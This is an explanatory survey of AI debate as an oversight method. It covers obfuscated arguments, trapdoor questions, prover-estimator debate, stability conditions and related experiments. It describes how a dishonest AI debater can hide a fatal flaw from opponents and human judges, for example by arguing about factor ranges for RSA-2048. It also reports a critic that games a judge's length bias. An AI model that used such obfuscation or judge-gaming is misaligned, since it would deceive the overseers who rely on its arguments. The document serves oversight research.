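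The judge could tell the two cases apart after learning that the opponent would have found any flaw in the argument. The lack of a specific objection would then be good evidence for the argument. But the honest debater may not know whether the opponent would have found a flaw, or may know it only from experience that the judge lacks.

This weakens the theoretical case for debate, which relied on debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers in the class MA. These are roughly the answers with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full, which a judge can then check using random choices. Breaking an argument into subclaims would then not let the judge trust any more answers than a fully written-out argument does.

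The experimental evidence is limited. Barnes and Christiano published sample arguments but did not report how often such arguments won. In the interview with Filan, Barnes said that they had written several of these arguments and looked them over, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. A reader of the 2020 post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. A mistake that escapes one physicist may be obvious to another, especially when the first has played both sides. The contribution of obfuscation is even harder to measure in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters can also be vague or change the subject. AI systems with more practice might be better at obfuscation than people, though.

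Later work still treats the problem as serious, partly because in some mathematical cases a flaw is certain to exist but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls the problem the main way debate could fail to give the answer that unlimited human checking would give. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes possible fixes as an area of active research.

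### Three disputes about one number

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has made public. Suppose two parties disagree about whether it is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself. How hard the dispute is to settle depends on how they argue.

**A Fermat test.** By Fermat's little theorem, if N is prime and doesn't divide the base a, then a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. Any other remainder proves that N is composite. For N = 91 and a = 2, the exponent is 90, or 1011010 in binary. The calculation starts with 2 and goes through the binary digits after the first. At each digit, it squares the current number, doubles the result if the digit is 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 91. The remainders are 4, 32, 46, 23, 57 and 64. Since the last one isn't 1, 91 is composite.

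For RSA-2048, the same test takes about 2,048 squarings, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second. A client can ask two servers to run it with an agreed base. If they report different remainders, 11 rounds of bisection lead to a single squaring, which the client does itself. Each state is a number of at most 256 bytes, so the servers don't even need to hash it. The honest server never finds a factor and doesn't have to. (A remainder of 1 would have settled nothing, because a few composite numbers pass the test. One of them is 341, with base 2.)

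The client could instead ask the servers to use trial division, dividing N by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to its square root and recording whether any division leaves no remainder. This takes about 2^1024 steps, or more than 10^308. The client could easily do its part, because bisection would need only about 1,024 rounds and the last step is one division. But the servers could not finish the computation, which would take over 10^290 seconds at a billion billion divisions per second. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

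An honest server can use the Fermat test to learn that some division must leave no remainder. But it doesn't know whether that division is in the first half of the run, which is the first question in the bisection. If it could answer all 1,024 such questions, it could use the answers to find a factor. If it guesses, it will almost certainly end up defending a division that does leave a remainder, and lose to a server that answered "no factor so far" every time.

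In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. Factors come in pairs, so the debaters only need to consider numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. The dishonest debater picks X so that its opponent thinks a factor is equally likely on either side. The opponent knows from the Fermat test that one of the two claims is false, but not which one. Whichever claim it disputes, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and claims that neither part contains a factor.

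| | Fermat test | Trial division | Debate about ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to carry out the method in full | About 2,048 | About 2^1024 | About 2^1024 |
| Rounds needed to reach one step | 11 | About 1,024 | About 1,024, if each split halves the range |
| Can the honest party tell which half is false? | Yes, because it ran the test | No | No |
| Who chose the method? | The client | The client | The dishonest debater |

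In the second dispute, unlike the first, the honest party cannot run the whole computation, though the client's work stays small. In the third, the dishonest party chooses the method instead of the client. A client has no reason to order a computation that nobody can finish, and if a server claims to have a result, the client can tell from the computation's length that the server is bluffing. A debater, however, can choose an argument because nobody can check it, and can state that argument without doing any division.

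The honest debater can present the Fermat test as its own argument, along with a proof that the test never classifies a prime as composite. The dishonest debater can then reply that the proof contains an error, but say that it can't locate the error. If the judge has no independent view of which task is harder, both debaters seem to be in the same position.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause a problem in practice. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding an error in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge would then treat the opponent's failure to find an error as evidence for the proof, and give very little weight to the honest debater's failure to find a factor. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that depend on factoring. Barnes and Christiano expect this to be harder with ordinary arguments,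 and note that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

### Questions that only the debaters can answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds a second oracle, D, which represents what the AI knows, to the oracle H, which represents human judgment. Each answers a question with yes, no or "don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't, such as those for which the AI has learned a reliable shortcut. The model assumes that every answer from D also has a justification in steps that people can judge, though the justification may be very long.

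Suppose that the AI's own argument consists of 1,000 questions to D, and that justifying each answer to a person takes 1,000 steps. The full human version has a million steps. To avoid writing it out, the debaters could proceed as follows:

1. A writes out its own argument of 1,000 steps.
2. B points to a step that it says is wrong.
3. A writes out the 1,000 human-level steps behind that one.
4. B points to one of these, and the referee checks it, asking a person if necessary.

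A has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With k levels and t steps in each expansion, A writes about kt steps instead of t^k, so the saving grows quickly with the number of levels.

The method fails when B has to choose a step in A's argument. B can redo A's work and compare the answers if there is a single oracle, but if there are two, A can include questions for which D's real answer is "don't know" and write yes or no beside each. If exactly one of the 1,000 answers is wrong, neither debater can tell which. B then has to check the justification for every answer, which brings the total back to a million steps.

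The argument about RSA-2048 fits this description. A divides the numbers up to N into 1,000 intervals and writes "no prime factor here" beside each. At most two of these answers are wrong, because N has only two prime factors. But A claims knowledge it doesn't have in all 1,000. B knows this, because it can't answer the questions either, and would have a good case if it could prove to the referee that A was pretending.

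### Trapdoor questions

The same post suggests a way for B to do this. B picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a copy of A that has not seen the debate about the factors of the product. If the copy again writes "no prime factor here" beside every interval, B knows which of its answers are false. The primes are a trapdoor, a piece of secret information that makes a hard question easy for whoever has it.

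In the revised protocol, B can either dispute a step in A's argument as before or pose a trapdoor question. If the copy of A answers yes or no, B may continue the debate on the new question, where it can find the flaw. If the copy says "don't know", B must dispute a step in the original argument. This works only if B can create questions together with their hidden answers and A cannot tell them from questions that normally come up in debates. If B chose its primes in an unusual way, for instance, the copy might recognize the test and admit that it doesn't know.

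A reader of the post asked whether the copy could simply say "don't know" every time. Under the rules, A would not be penalized for this, and B would gain nothing. According to the reply, the referee would need some assurance that the two questions are about equally difficult, so that saying "don't know" to one would be evidence that A doesn't know the answer to the other. According to the same reply, however, nobody knew how to define this similarity in a precise and useful way, or how to make the protocol work.

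For some questions, B can't build a trapdoor. The post's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function that takes two strings, x and w, and returns a string of the same length as x. The question is whether, for a given x, some w makes the hash equal to a fixed value, such as all zeros. Anyone can check a proposed w by computing one hash. But to plant an answer, B would need to find a pair x and w that hashes to all zeros. With a good hash function, finding any such pair is infeasible, and for 256-bit hashes it would take about 2^256 attempts.

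The trapdoor becomes easy to build if the question specifies the target value as well as x. B can then pick x and w at random, compute their hash, and use the result as the target. Without seeing w, A can't tell this target from a random one. The post suggests that B's freedom to choose the target makes the difference. The same freedom helps with 3-SAT, where B can first choose values for the variables and then write clauses that those values satisfy.

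The post also tries to find a general condition under which B can always build trapdoors. Suppose each kind of question comes up in debates about as often as its opposite. B could then take a puzzle and a candidate solution, and choose which of the two questions to ask based on whether the candidate passes the check. However, this condition can force honest debaters to answer questions that are too hard for them. For example, a computer can easily decide whether a network contains a route of at most k links between two points. The opposite question is whether the network contains a route of more than k links that never visits a point twice, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

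It therefore remains unclear which problems trapdoor questions could handle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) instead has B assign probabilities to A's subclaims and doesn't require B to find the false one. In a comment on that proposal, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

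## Debate with probabilities instead of pointing to the flaw

A debater who knows that an argument contains a false subclaim, but not which one, can still say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as an answer to obfuscated arguments. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability. The prover must then pick one probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and in the last round a person judges the remaining claim directly. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) calls the prover Alice and the estimator Bob.

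### One round about RSA-2048

Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob knows from the Fermat test that it is composite, but neither of them can find a factor.

1. Bob puts the probability that the number is prime at 0. Alice says that this is too low.
2. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048 into three ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. She has chosen the ranges so that a factor is equally likely to be in each.
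3. Bob knows that exactly one of the three subclaims is false, and gives the first a probability of 2/3. His later estimates may depend on the earlier subclaims. If the first is true, he gives the second 1/2, and if the first two are true, he gives the third 0. Once one is false, the rest must be true.
4. The referee draws an answer to each subclaim using Bob's probabilities. One subclaim always comes out false, so the answers imply that the number is composite. This agrees with Bob's 0, and Alice earns nothing.
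5. Alice picks the first subclaim and says that 2/3 is too low.

If a person could now check the first range, Alice would gain 1/3 of a point if it contained no factor and lose 2/3 if it did. Containing no factor is twice as likely, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" would do no better. She can split the range into three again, but Bob then gives each part a 1/9 chance of containing a factor, and she again gains nothing on average.

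It matters that the estimates in step 3 are conditional. If Bob had treated the subclaims as independent, each with a probability of 2/3, his estimates would have implied a probability of 8/27 that all three were true. That would have contradicted his estimate of 0, and Alice would have earned a reward for saying it was too low.

In the earlier form of debate, Bob had to choose the range that contained the factor. Here, Alice has to know more about where the factor is than Bob's probabilities already reflect. If neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, Alice has no such knowledge.

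### When the estimator is the one lying

Now suppose Alice is right. She claims that a bridge is safe and cites three independent inspections, any two of which would be enough to show this. All three were sound, but Bob gives her main claim a probability of only 50%, which Alice says is too low. If Bob then gives each inspection a plausible 90%, his estimates imply that the bridge is safe with 97.2% probability. This contradicts his earlier 50%, so Alice earns a reward proportional to the gap. If he instead gives each inspection 50%, his estimates are consistent, but all three are far too low. Alice picks one, and a later round or the human judge exposes the error.

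Bob could try to make Alice lose more in the early rounds than she can win back. The rules prevent this by raising the stakes each round, so that the reward for catching him outweighs all her earlier losses. Under the main theorem's settings, each round is worth 80 times the one before when ε, the error the protocol tolerates, is 0.1.

Alice also needs a reward for being right when Bob is honest from the start. Before the first round, the referee therefore draws a yes or no using Bob's probability for the main claim, and pays Alice a small prize if it matches her answer. The theorem sets this prize at 1/n, where n is the length of the question in bits, and guarantees two things:

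- **Completeness.** If Alice knows the correct answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable, she can be honest and expect at least (1 − ε)/n, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob holds her average reward to at most 1/n times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η.

Together these make honesty Alice's best policy. If she can make stable arguments on nearly all questions, and Bob gives his best reply to her strategy, she ends up answering more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of them correctly, or over 96% when ε is 1%. Soundness doesn't need stability, so Alice still can't gain by lying when no stable argument exists. Her average reward then falls below a known threshold, so the trainer can see that training has failed.

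### How much work the estimator has to do

Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, but he doesn't need to know which subclaims are true. Here, "can't distinguish" means that no test built from Alice's strategy would, on average over many questions, separate answers drawn from Bob's probabilities from the correct ones. The proof starts by making every combination of answers equally likely. If some test distinguishes the drawn answers from the correct ones, the proof adjusts the probabilities to counter that test, then looks for another. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left. Bob's final strategy combines the tests used along the way, so it consists mostly of repeated calls to Alice's strategy.

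This is why his effort is comparable to hers, though only in the complexity-theoretic sense. The bound on Bob's work grows in proportion to q × 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 192 for three subclaims and over ten million for ten. The bound also contains n/η², and η has to be smaller than the prize for the guarantee to be meaningful. For a question of 1,000 bits and ε of 1%, n/η² alone is about 10^13 if η is ε/n. The theorem therefore guarantees a saving only when the human-checkable argument would be even longer than the bound.

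Nobody can run the construction, either, because each adjustment compares Bob's probabilities with the correct answers. The proof shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but training would have to find it by other means. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Pfau asked whether showing only that such strategies exist is too weak a result to matter in practice.

Bob must also have access to whatever Alice knows. Irving explained in the same discussion that the two should be the same model or similar ones. A stronger Alice could make arguments that she can follow but Bob can't.

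### Stability and its correction

An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims cause only small errors about its conclusion. Formally, it is (ε, ρ)-stable if shifting the subclaims' probabilities by less than ε from the correct answers shifts the conclusion's probability by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. The theorem uses ρ = 1/2, so with ε = 0.1, someone who is at least 90% sure of each true subclaim should be at least 95% sure of the conclusion. The bridge argument meets this standard, because 90% confidence in each inspection gives 97.2% confidence that the bridge is safe. If the bridge were safe only when all three inspections were sound, that confidence would be 72.9%, and the argument would not be stable.

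Without this condition, Bob could lie about the conclusion and spread the error across the subclaims so that each estimate was only slightly off, leaving Alice no large mistake to point to.

In a version dated 23 July 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. Changing this definition can affect only completeness, because soundness doesn't use it. Such a definition needs particular care about which probabilities the errors are measured from, because no argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims could satisfy the condition at every possible set of probabilities. Moving all the subclaims' probabilities from 0 to 1 takes eleven steps of just under 0.1 each. If each step changed the conclusion's probability by less than 0.05, the total change would be less than 0.55, so the conclusion could not go from 0 to 1.

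The other is whether errors may occur together. In the bridge argument, if each inspection has an independent 10% chance of being unsound, the conclusion has a 2.8% chance of failing. If the inspections always fail in pairs, the conclusion's chance of failing rises to 15%, even though each inspection still has a 10% chance of being unsound. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which Brown-Cohen co-wrote in October 2026, equates stability with fractional block sensitivity, a measure that allows for such combinations. It is the largest factor by which small doubts about the subclaims can grow into doubt about the conclusion, however they are combined. For the three inspections it is 1.5.

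### Correct arguments that lose

Under the stability condition, Alice can be right and still have no argument that the protocol accepts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* illustrates this with a claim that holds if a majority of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must not support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching a lie by checking one at random. If she says that 50 do, a single paper that doesn't would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The sensitivity is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

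The October paper builds a simpler protocol on this idea. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, she loses at once, even if the claim is true. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities taken from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. With a limit of ρ and d levels, a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For five levels of 99 papers each, a full search would cover 9.5 billion claims, but with a limit of 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie in each debate.

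This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the 2025 one holds only on average, and each debater can follow its honest strategy without knowing the other's. But the guarantee doesn't cover more problems. The paper proves that if an argument's sensitivity is at least ρ at every level, any protocol that can only ask people questions, without a model of how they reach their answers, needs on the order of ρ^d questions.

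More evidence can sometimes stabilize an argument that is too delicate. The 2025 proof uses von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts, and replaces each human judgment with a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. With five-way votes, the evidence needed multiplies by five at each level, so six levels require 15,625 pieces for each original judgment. Someone also has to know that the pieces are independent, and asking people about each one doesn't establish that.

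Barnes objects that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. In Barnes's view, a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this would also rule out many honest arguments, as the stability condition does. However, honest debaters in the early experiments may just have argued badly. Barnes thinks they could perhaps have used more independent lines of evidence.

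### Would bisection pass the test?

A long deterministic computation is about as delicate as an argument can be, because one wrong step can change the result. The following comparison is an inference from the published definitions, not a published result.

In a trace of a trillion steps, each step can be treated as a subclaim that Bob is unsure about. Bisection splits the trace into two halves, and the result follows only if both are correct. If Bob has a 10% doubt about each half, his doubt about the whole is 19%, or 20% if the halves are never both wrong. The stability condition allows only 5%, so the computation fails it at the first split. The sensitivity at each level is only 2, which is small compared with the example of the 99 papers, but it compounds over 40 levels.

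| Argument | Sensitivity per level | Levels | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support each claim | About 4 | 5 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 of 99 papers support each claim | 50 | 5 | 1 in 312.5 million |
| Both halves of a trace are correct | 2 | 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |

In the last case, Bob would do just as well by checking a random step. The two-server protocol avoids this problem because the honest server has run the program, so it doesn't have to divide probability between the two halves. More evidence of von Neumann's kind would be hard to find for such a computation, since rerunning the same program on the same kind of machine would repeat any bug.

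### An experiment with small language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate on language models. It appears to be the only one so far. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Both debaters started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the debaters for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round.

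Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover also barely changed from its starting model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

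Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because incentives that favor honesty in theory don't give a model enough to learn from in training. Their results are weak evidence for this. Their models couldn't break a claim into relevant parts, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a skilled prover tries to mislead. They also didn't measure obfuscation, and Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates as limitations. The estimator had an easier task than the theory assumes, since it was trained on the judge's verdict on every subclaim, while the protocol calls for a verdict only in the last round. It still failed to improve, which suggests that estimating probabilities for free-form claims is hard for models of this size.

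Brown-Cohen and Irving had warned that the protocol as written might be too restrictive for a working training method, and suggested keeping only its main features. Experiments with other forms of debate don't test this protocol. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, for example, most of the benefit at test time came from a critic's first message, and the critic pointed out problems instead of estimating probabilities. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original report on obfuscated arguments had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and hoped to build datasets designed to provoke it.

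## Which conditions make a flaw findable

The client of two servers finds a false step every time, while prover-estimator debate gives up on finding one and tries to make lying unprofitable instead. Every protocol assumes that at least one party is honest. Beyond that, seven conditions account for most of the differences between them:

1. Fixed procedure: someone other than the party under suspicion chose the method and the starting point before the dispute began.
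2. Single values: every intermediate claim has exactly one right value.
3. Known values: the honest party already has those values because it has done the work.
4. Traceable errors: a wrong result implies a wrong step, and the parties' visible disagreements lead to it.
5. Reliable referee: the referee judges a single step correctly.
6. Binding claims: no party can revise what it said earlier.
7. Affordable replies: the honest party can pay for every answer it has to give.

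| Case | Fixed procedure | Single values | Known values | Traceable errors | Reliable referee | Binding claims | Affordable replies | Is the flaw found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always |
| Rollup, one attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unless the contract has a bug | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the contract is right |
| Rollup, many attackers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unless the contract has a bug | With history commitments | Depends on the design | Yes, unless the honest side runs out of money |
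| Training a neural network | Yes | If the order of arithmetic is fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with identical arithmetic |
| Comparing two models | Yes | Yes | Often only after exponential work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not | Yes, given enough computing power |
| Fully written-out debate | Not always | As probabilities | Yes | Yes | Assumed | Yes | If the argument is short enough | Usually |
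| Debate by subquestions | No | Often | No | An error exists, but nothing leads to it | Assumed | With cross-examination | Yes | Not if the argument is obfuscated |
| Debate with probabilities | No | Assumed | Not needed by the challenger | No | Assumed | Yes | In theory | No, but lying doesn't pay on average |

The weaker cases tend to lack several conditions at once, so the table can't show how much each one matters. Removing the conditions one at a time helps show this.

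### Removing one condition at a time

A dishonest party that chooses the method can choose one that nobody can check. Two servers can show that RSA-2048 is composite with a Fermat test of about 2,000 steps, but if a debater argues about ranges of possible factors instead, its opponent has to guess which range contains one. Starting from the wrong state is also dangerous, as when Celo's proving program began from a string of zeros instead of the agreed state. For arguments in words, the division into steps is also a choice. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that when a strong language model marks the steps in long reasoning, the boundaries change between attempts and the model may alter the text. Most researchers instead start a new step at every blank line, which gives the same steps each time but lets the writer of the text decide how big they are.

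If a step can have more than one valid result, bisection can end at a difference that isn't an error. For example, two honest trainers whose GPUs round differently will disagree at some step, and bisection will find that step. A referee that accepts small differences avoids this problem, but a dishonest trainer can then move the model away from the correct one through a series of errors that are each small enough to pass the check.

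An error can't be traced to a single step if every step is right and the conclusion is still wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of an AI agent doing social science research, which could calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write about the most surprising one. Each number would be correct, but with so many subgroups, chance alone will produce a surprise. The error is choosing the analysis after seeing the results, and a referee who checks one calculation will not find it.

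A referee that is wrong about one kind of step can be wrong about the whole dispute, because a dishonest party can steer the search towards such a step by changing its story along the way. Optimism's auditors found a single faulty instruction in a contract that may have handled nearly every other step correctly. The referee's reliability therefore depends on how it handles its worst steps, not an average one. The same applies to a human judge with a predictable blind spot.

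If claims are not binding, an attacker can post a true result and defend it badly, or a debater can decide what a word means after seeing the objection. But some disputes need no commitments in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a circuit made of alternating layers of AND and OR gates. Alice says the output is 0. The last gate is an AND gate, so one of its inputs must be 0, and she points to it. That input comes from an OR gate. If Bob thinks this gate's value is 1, he points to an input that is 1. They continue down to a single bit of the original input, which the referee reads. For a circuit 20 layers deep, the referee reads at most 21 bits. Nobody writes down the gate values beforehand, but the honest player has to know them to choose the right input at each turn.

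An honest party with the right answer can still lose if it lacks the resources to reply. The scarce resource is money in a rollup and may be the judge's attention in a debate. In the mathematics experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge favored length, so the critic's replies grew longer until it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections in full.

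### Why known values matter most

The dispute about the factors of RSA-2048 shows how little the other six conditions help against an obfuscated argument. Suppose the client fixes the ranges in advance. Each range either contains a factor or doesn't, and if the conclusion is false, so is the claim about some range. The referee never makes a mistake in a division, all claims are in writing, and nobody charges for replies. The honest debater still can't say which claim is false. But if it knows the smaller of the two primes, it can name the range that contains that prime at every level until a single division is left, even if its opponent chooses the ranges.

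*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. Legislators passed the laws without noticing those phrases. The text was public, and nobody could change it after the vote, but the legislators lacked an opponent of Moses who knew the law as well as he did.

Knowing the values is a separate condition from having a fixed procedure. An honest server has the values because the client ordered a program it could run, but a client can also order trial division on a number so large that nobody could finish. Conversely, in a fully written-out debate, the party under suspicion may propose the plan, and its opponent can still find an error by carrying it out.

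The condition that values be known also overlaps with the condition that replies be feasible to compute, because a party with unlimited computing power could work out any value during the dispute. In practice, it matters when the work is done and who pays for it. A server runs the program because the client wants the result, and a dispute adds fairly little work. A prover that compares two models may need to evaluate them on every possible input, work that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

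Prover-estimator debate raises a more serious objection because its challenger doesn't need the values. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* doesn't require them either; its challenger only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to sample the right subclaims. Both protocols work only for arguments that can tolerate some errors. For more fragile arguments, that paper's lower bound applies even if the referee sees the whole tree of claims and has an honest challenger's help. The method for written-out debates could settle the same dispute with one question to a person, but the debaters would have to work through every claim in the tree. The side defending a true answer still needs to know the answers to its own subclaims. The challenger can therefore do without known values when an argument is robust, but it is hard to see what could replace them in a long computation or a contract.

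It is also unclear how often honest parties need values they can't obtain. In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter suggested that obfuscation might be possible only in circumstances people could learn to recognize, since the chance of error has to be spread over many claims. A reply distinguished factoring from requests such as "find me the best X". A debater may know that its best answer so far could be improved, but an opponent with more time can usually find the improvement. One could therefore give each side extra resources in turn and see whether the verdict changes. With factoring, extra work yields almost no information until it finds a factor. If most practical questions are like the search for the best X, an honest party can often obtain the values it needs when given extra resources.

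### Errors in the search and in the verdict

An honest party may know the values only imperfectly. Suppose a debate bisects a million-step argument in 20 rounds, and in each round the honest debater must judge whether its opponent's claim about the midpoint is true. If it is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it judges all 20 claims correctly with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. One mistake is usually enough to lose. If the debater rejects a true claim, the search moves to a stretch that may contain no error. If it accepts a false claim, the search moves past the error, and the opponent may have reasoned correctly from there on.

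The judge can err only once, at the last step. A judge who is right 99% of the time lowers the overall chance of success from 82% to 81%. With the same judge, raising the debater's accuracy to 99.9% would bring the total to 97%. The debater could also take the majority of three independent attempts at each midpoint, which would keep the search on course more than 99% of the time. However, copies of the same model are likely to share mistakes, and a majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that all of them make.

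Errors also accumulate when a person checks many steps directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that adding checks lets fewer false claims through but makes the person more likely to reject a true one. If one failed check is enough to reject a claim, and the person makes a mistake on 1% of checks, 20 checks will reject about 18% of true claims. Bisection moves the work of checking many steps from the judge to the debaters, which helps if they are more accurate than the judge.

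How reliably people judge a single step is uncertain. In an experiment by the research organization Ought (2020), each participant saw only one step of an argument about a text and rated how likely a claim was to be true given the subclaims or quotations supporting it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that the ratings could expose some invalid arguments, but that judgments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

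Experts agree more often on whether an argument contains an error than on where the error is. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked six annotators to read 18 numbered solutions that language models had written to very hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one. The low figure is a bigger problem for the honest debater, who has to find the wrong step, than for the referee, who only has to judge a step that someone else has singled out.

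A referee may also judge steps by the conclusion they lead to. In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven language models solutions with wrong final answers and told the models that these answers were correct. The share of solutions in which the models flagged errors was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the true answers. For flawless solutions, showing the models a false "correct answer" raised that share by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) describes a system that limits this risk. The system looks for conflicting claims in several attempts at the same question and sends up to three conflicts to a verifier. The verifier works out the disputed fact before comparing the claims, and doesn't see the proposed final answers or how many attempts reached each one.

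### What arguments in words lack

Words can shift in meaning from one step to the next, so a claim may have no single value, and whoever made it may not be held to it. *CoEvo* (2026), a method for training a model in causal reasoning, avoids this by expressing every step in one scheme fixed in advance, so two wordings of the same claim don't count as a disagreement. When two lines of reasoning do conflict, the challenger names a rule and a query that would separate them, and an automatic check runs the query, so persuasion doesn't affect the result. If the query concerns something the model had no way to observe, the check rejects it and neither side is penalized. The method requires a scheme that covers the subject, and most open questions lack one.

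An expert may also know the right answer without having reached it through steps that anyone could inspect. A doctor who recognizes a disease at a glance can write a justification afterwards, but that justification is a new argument and may contain mistakes of its own. Language models run into a similar problem. Of the 237 solutions in the main study by Yeadon and colleagues, 154 had the right final answer, and 24 of those contained a real error. A model can reach a right answer through a memorized fact, a lucky guess or two errors that cancel out. If exposing one flaw were enough to win a debate, about one in six of these right answers would lose. (All 83 solutions with wrong answers contained a false step, though this is true partly by definition, because a wrong final answer is itself a false claim.)

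Many conclusions rest on a large number of weak pieces of evidence, and a flaw in one piece should not decide the debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes the classic strategy in debate as showing that all the supporting claims are correct. Such an argument is also the easiest place to hide a decisive mistake, because every claim has to hold. If a conclusion depends on judgments about 50 papers, and each judgment is right 99% of the time, all 50 are right only about 61% of the time. A conclusion that needs only a clear majority of its evidence can survive several such mistakes, but the debaters then have to argue about how many pieces could fail and whether they would fail together, which a referee can't settle by looking at any one paper.

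### Code, literature reviews and formal proofs

Some subjects meet more of the conditions than ordinary arguments do. A claim that a deterministic program prints a particular result for a given input can meet all seven, because the run provides a trace. A claim that the program is correct covers every possible input, and usually nobody has tried them all. To refute the claim, the challenger needs a counterexample, an input for which the program gives the wrong output. A referee can check a counterexample by running the program, but the challenger may be unable to find one if only a secret input triggers the fault.

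The tests that define correct output can also be wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The transcripts revealed mismatches between the written tasks and their tests, and the team used them to build a corrected version. A debate can therefore expose an error in the standard people would have used to judge it.

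A literature review that follows a fixed plan is less like a computation. In the caffeine example, the plan turns much of the weighing of evidence into arithmetic, and an honest debater can carry out the plan on the same studies. Only the judgments about "clear" flaws still have no single answer. But a debater that writes the plan after reading the studies can choose the rules that give the answer it wants, much as the social science agent chose its subgroup.

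Formal proofs remove the need to search for a flaw. A program such as Lean checks every step, so it doesn't matter that the party under suspicion chose the argument or that its opponent can't follow it. But the formal statement may not match the claim its author meant to prove. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* raises this concern about a method that turns informal proofs into formal ones. Small conventions can cause a mismatch. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A statement that relies on ordinary subtraction may therefore be true in Lean for a reason its author never intended.

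A dispute about the statement is much shorter than one about the proof, but it takes place in ordinary language. Yeadon and colleagues found this difficulty in physics. One question about metal fatigue depended on a maximum number of loading cycles but did not give it. The official answer assumed ten million, although one million is an equally standard choice. A solver who chose one million would be marked wrong despite making no mistake in any step. Of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

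### Experiments with checkable steps

No published experiment appears to vary how checkable the steps are while keeping the questions, models and rules of debate the same. The closest is Elasky and colleagues' study of debates about programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It had no significant effect in the other two.

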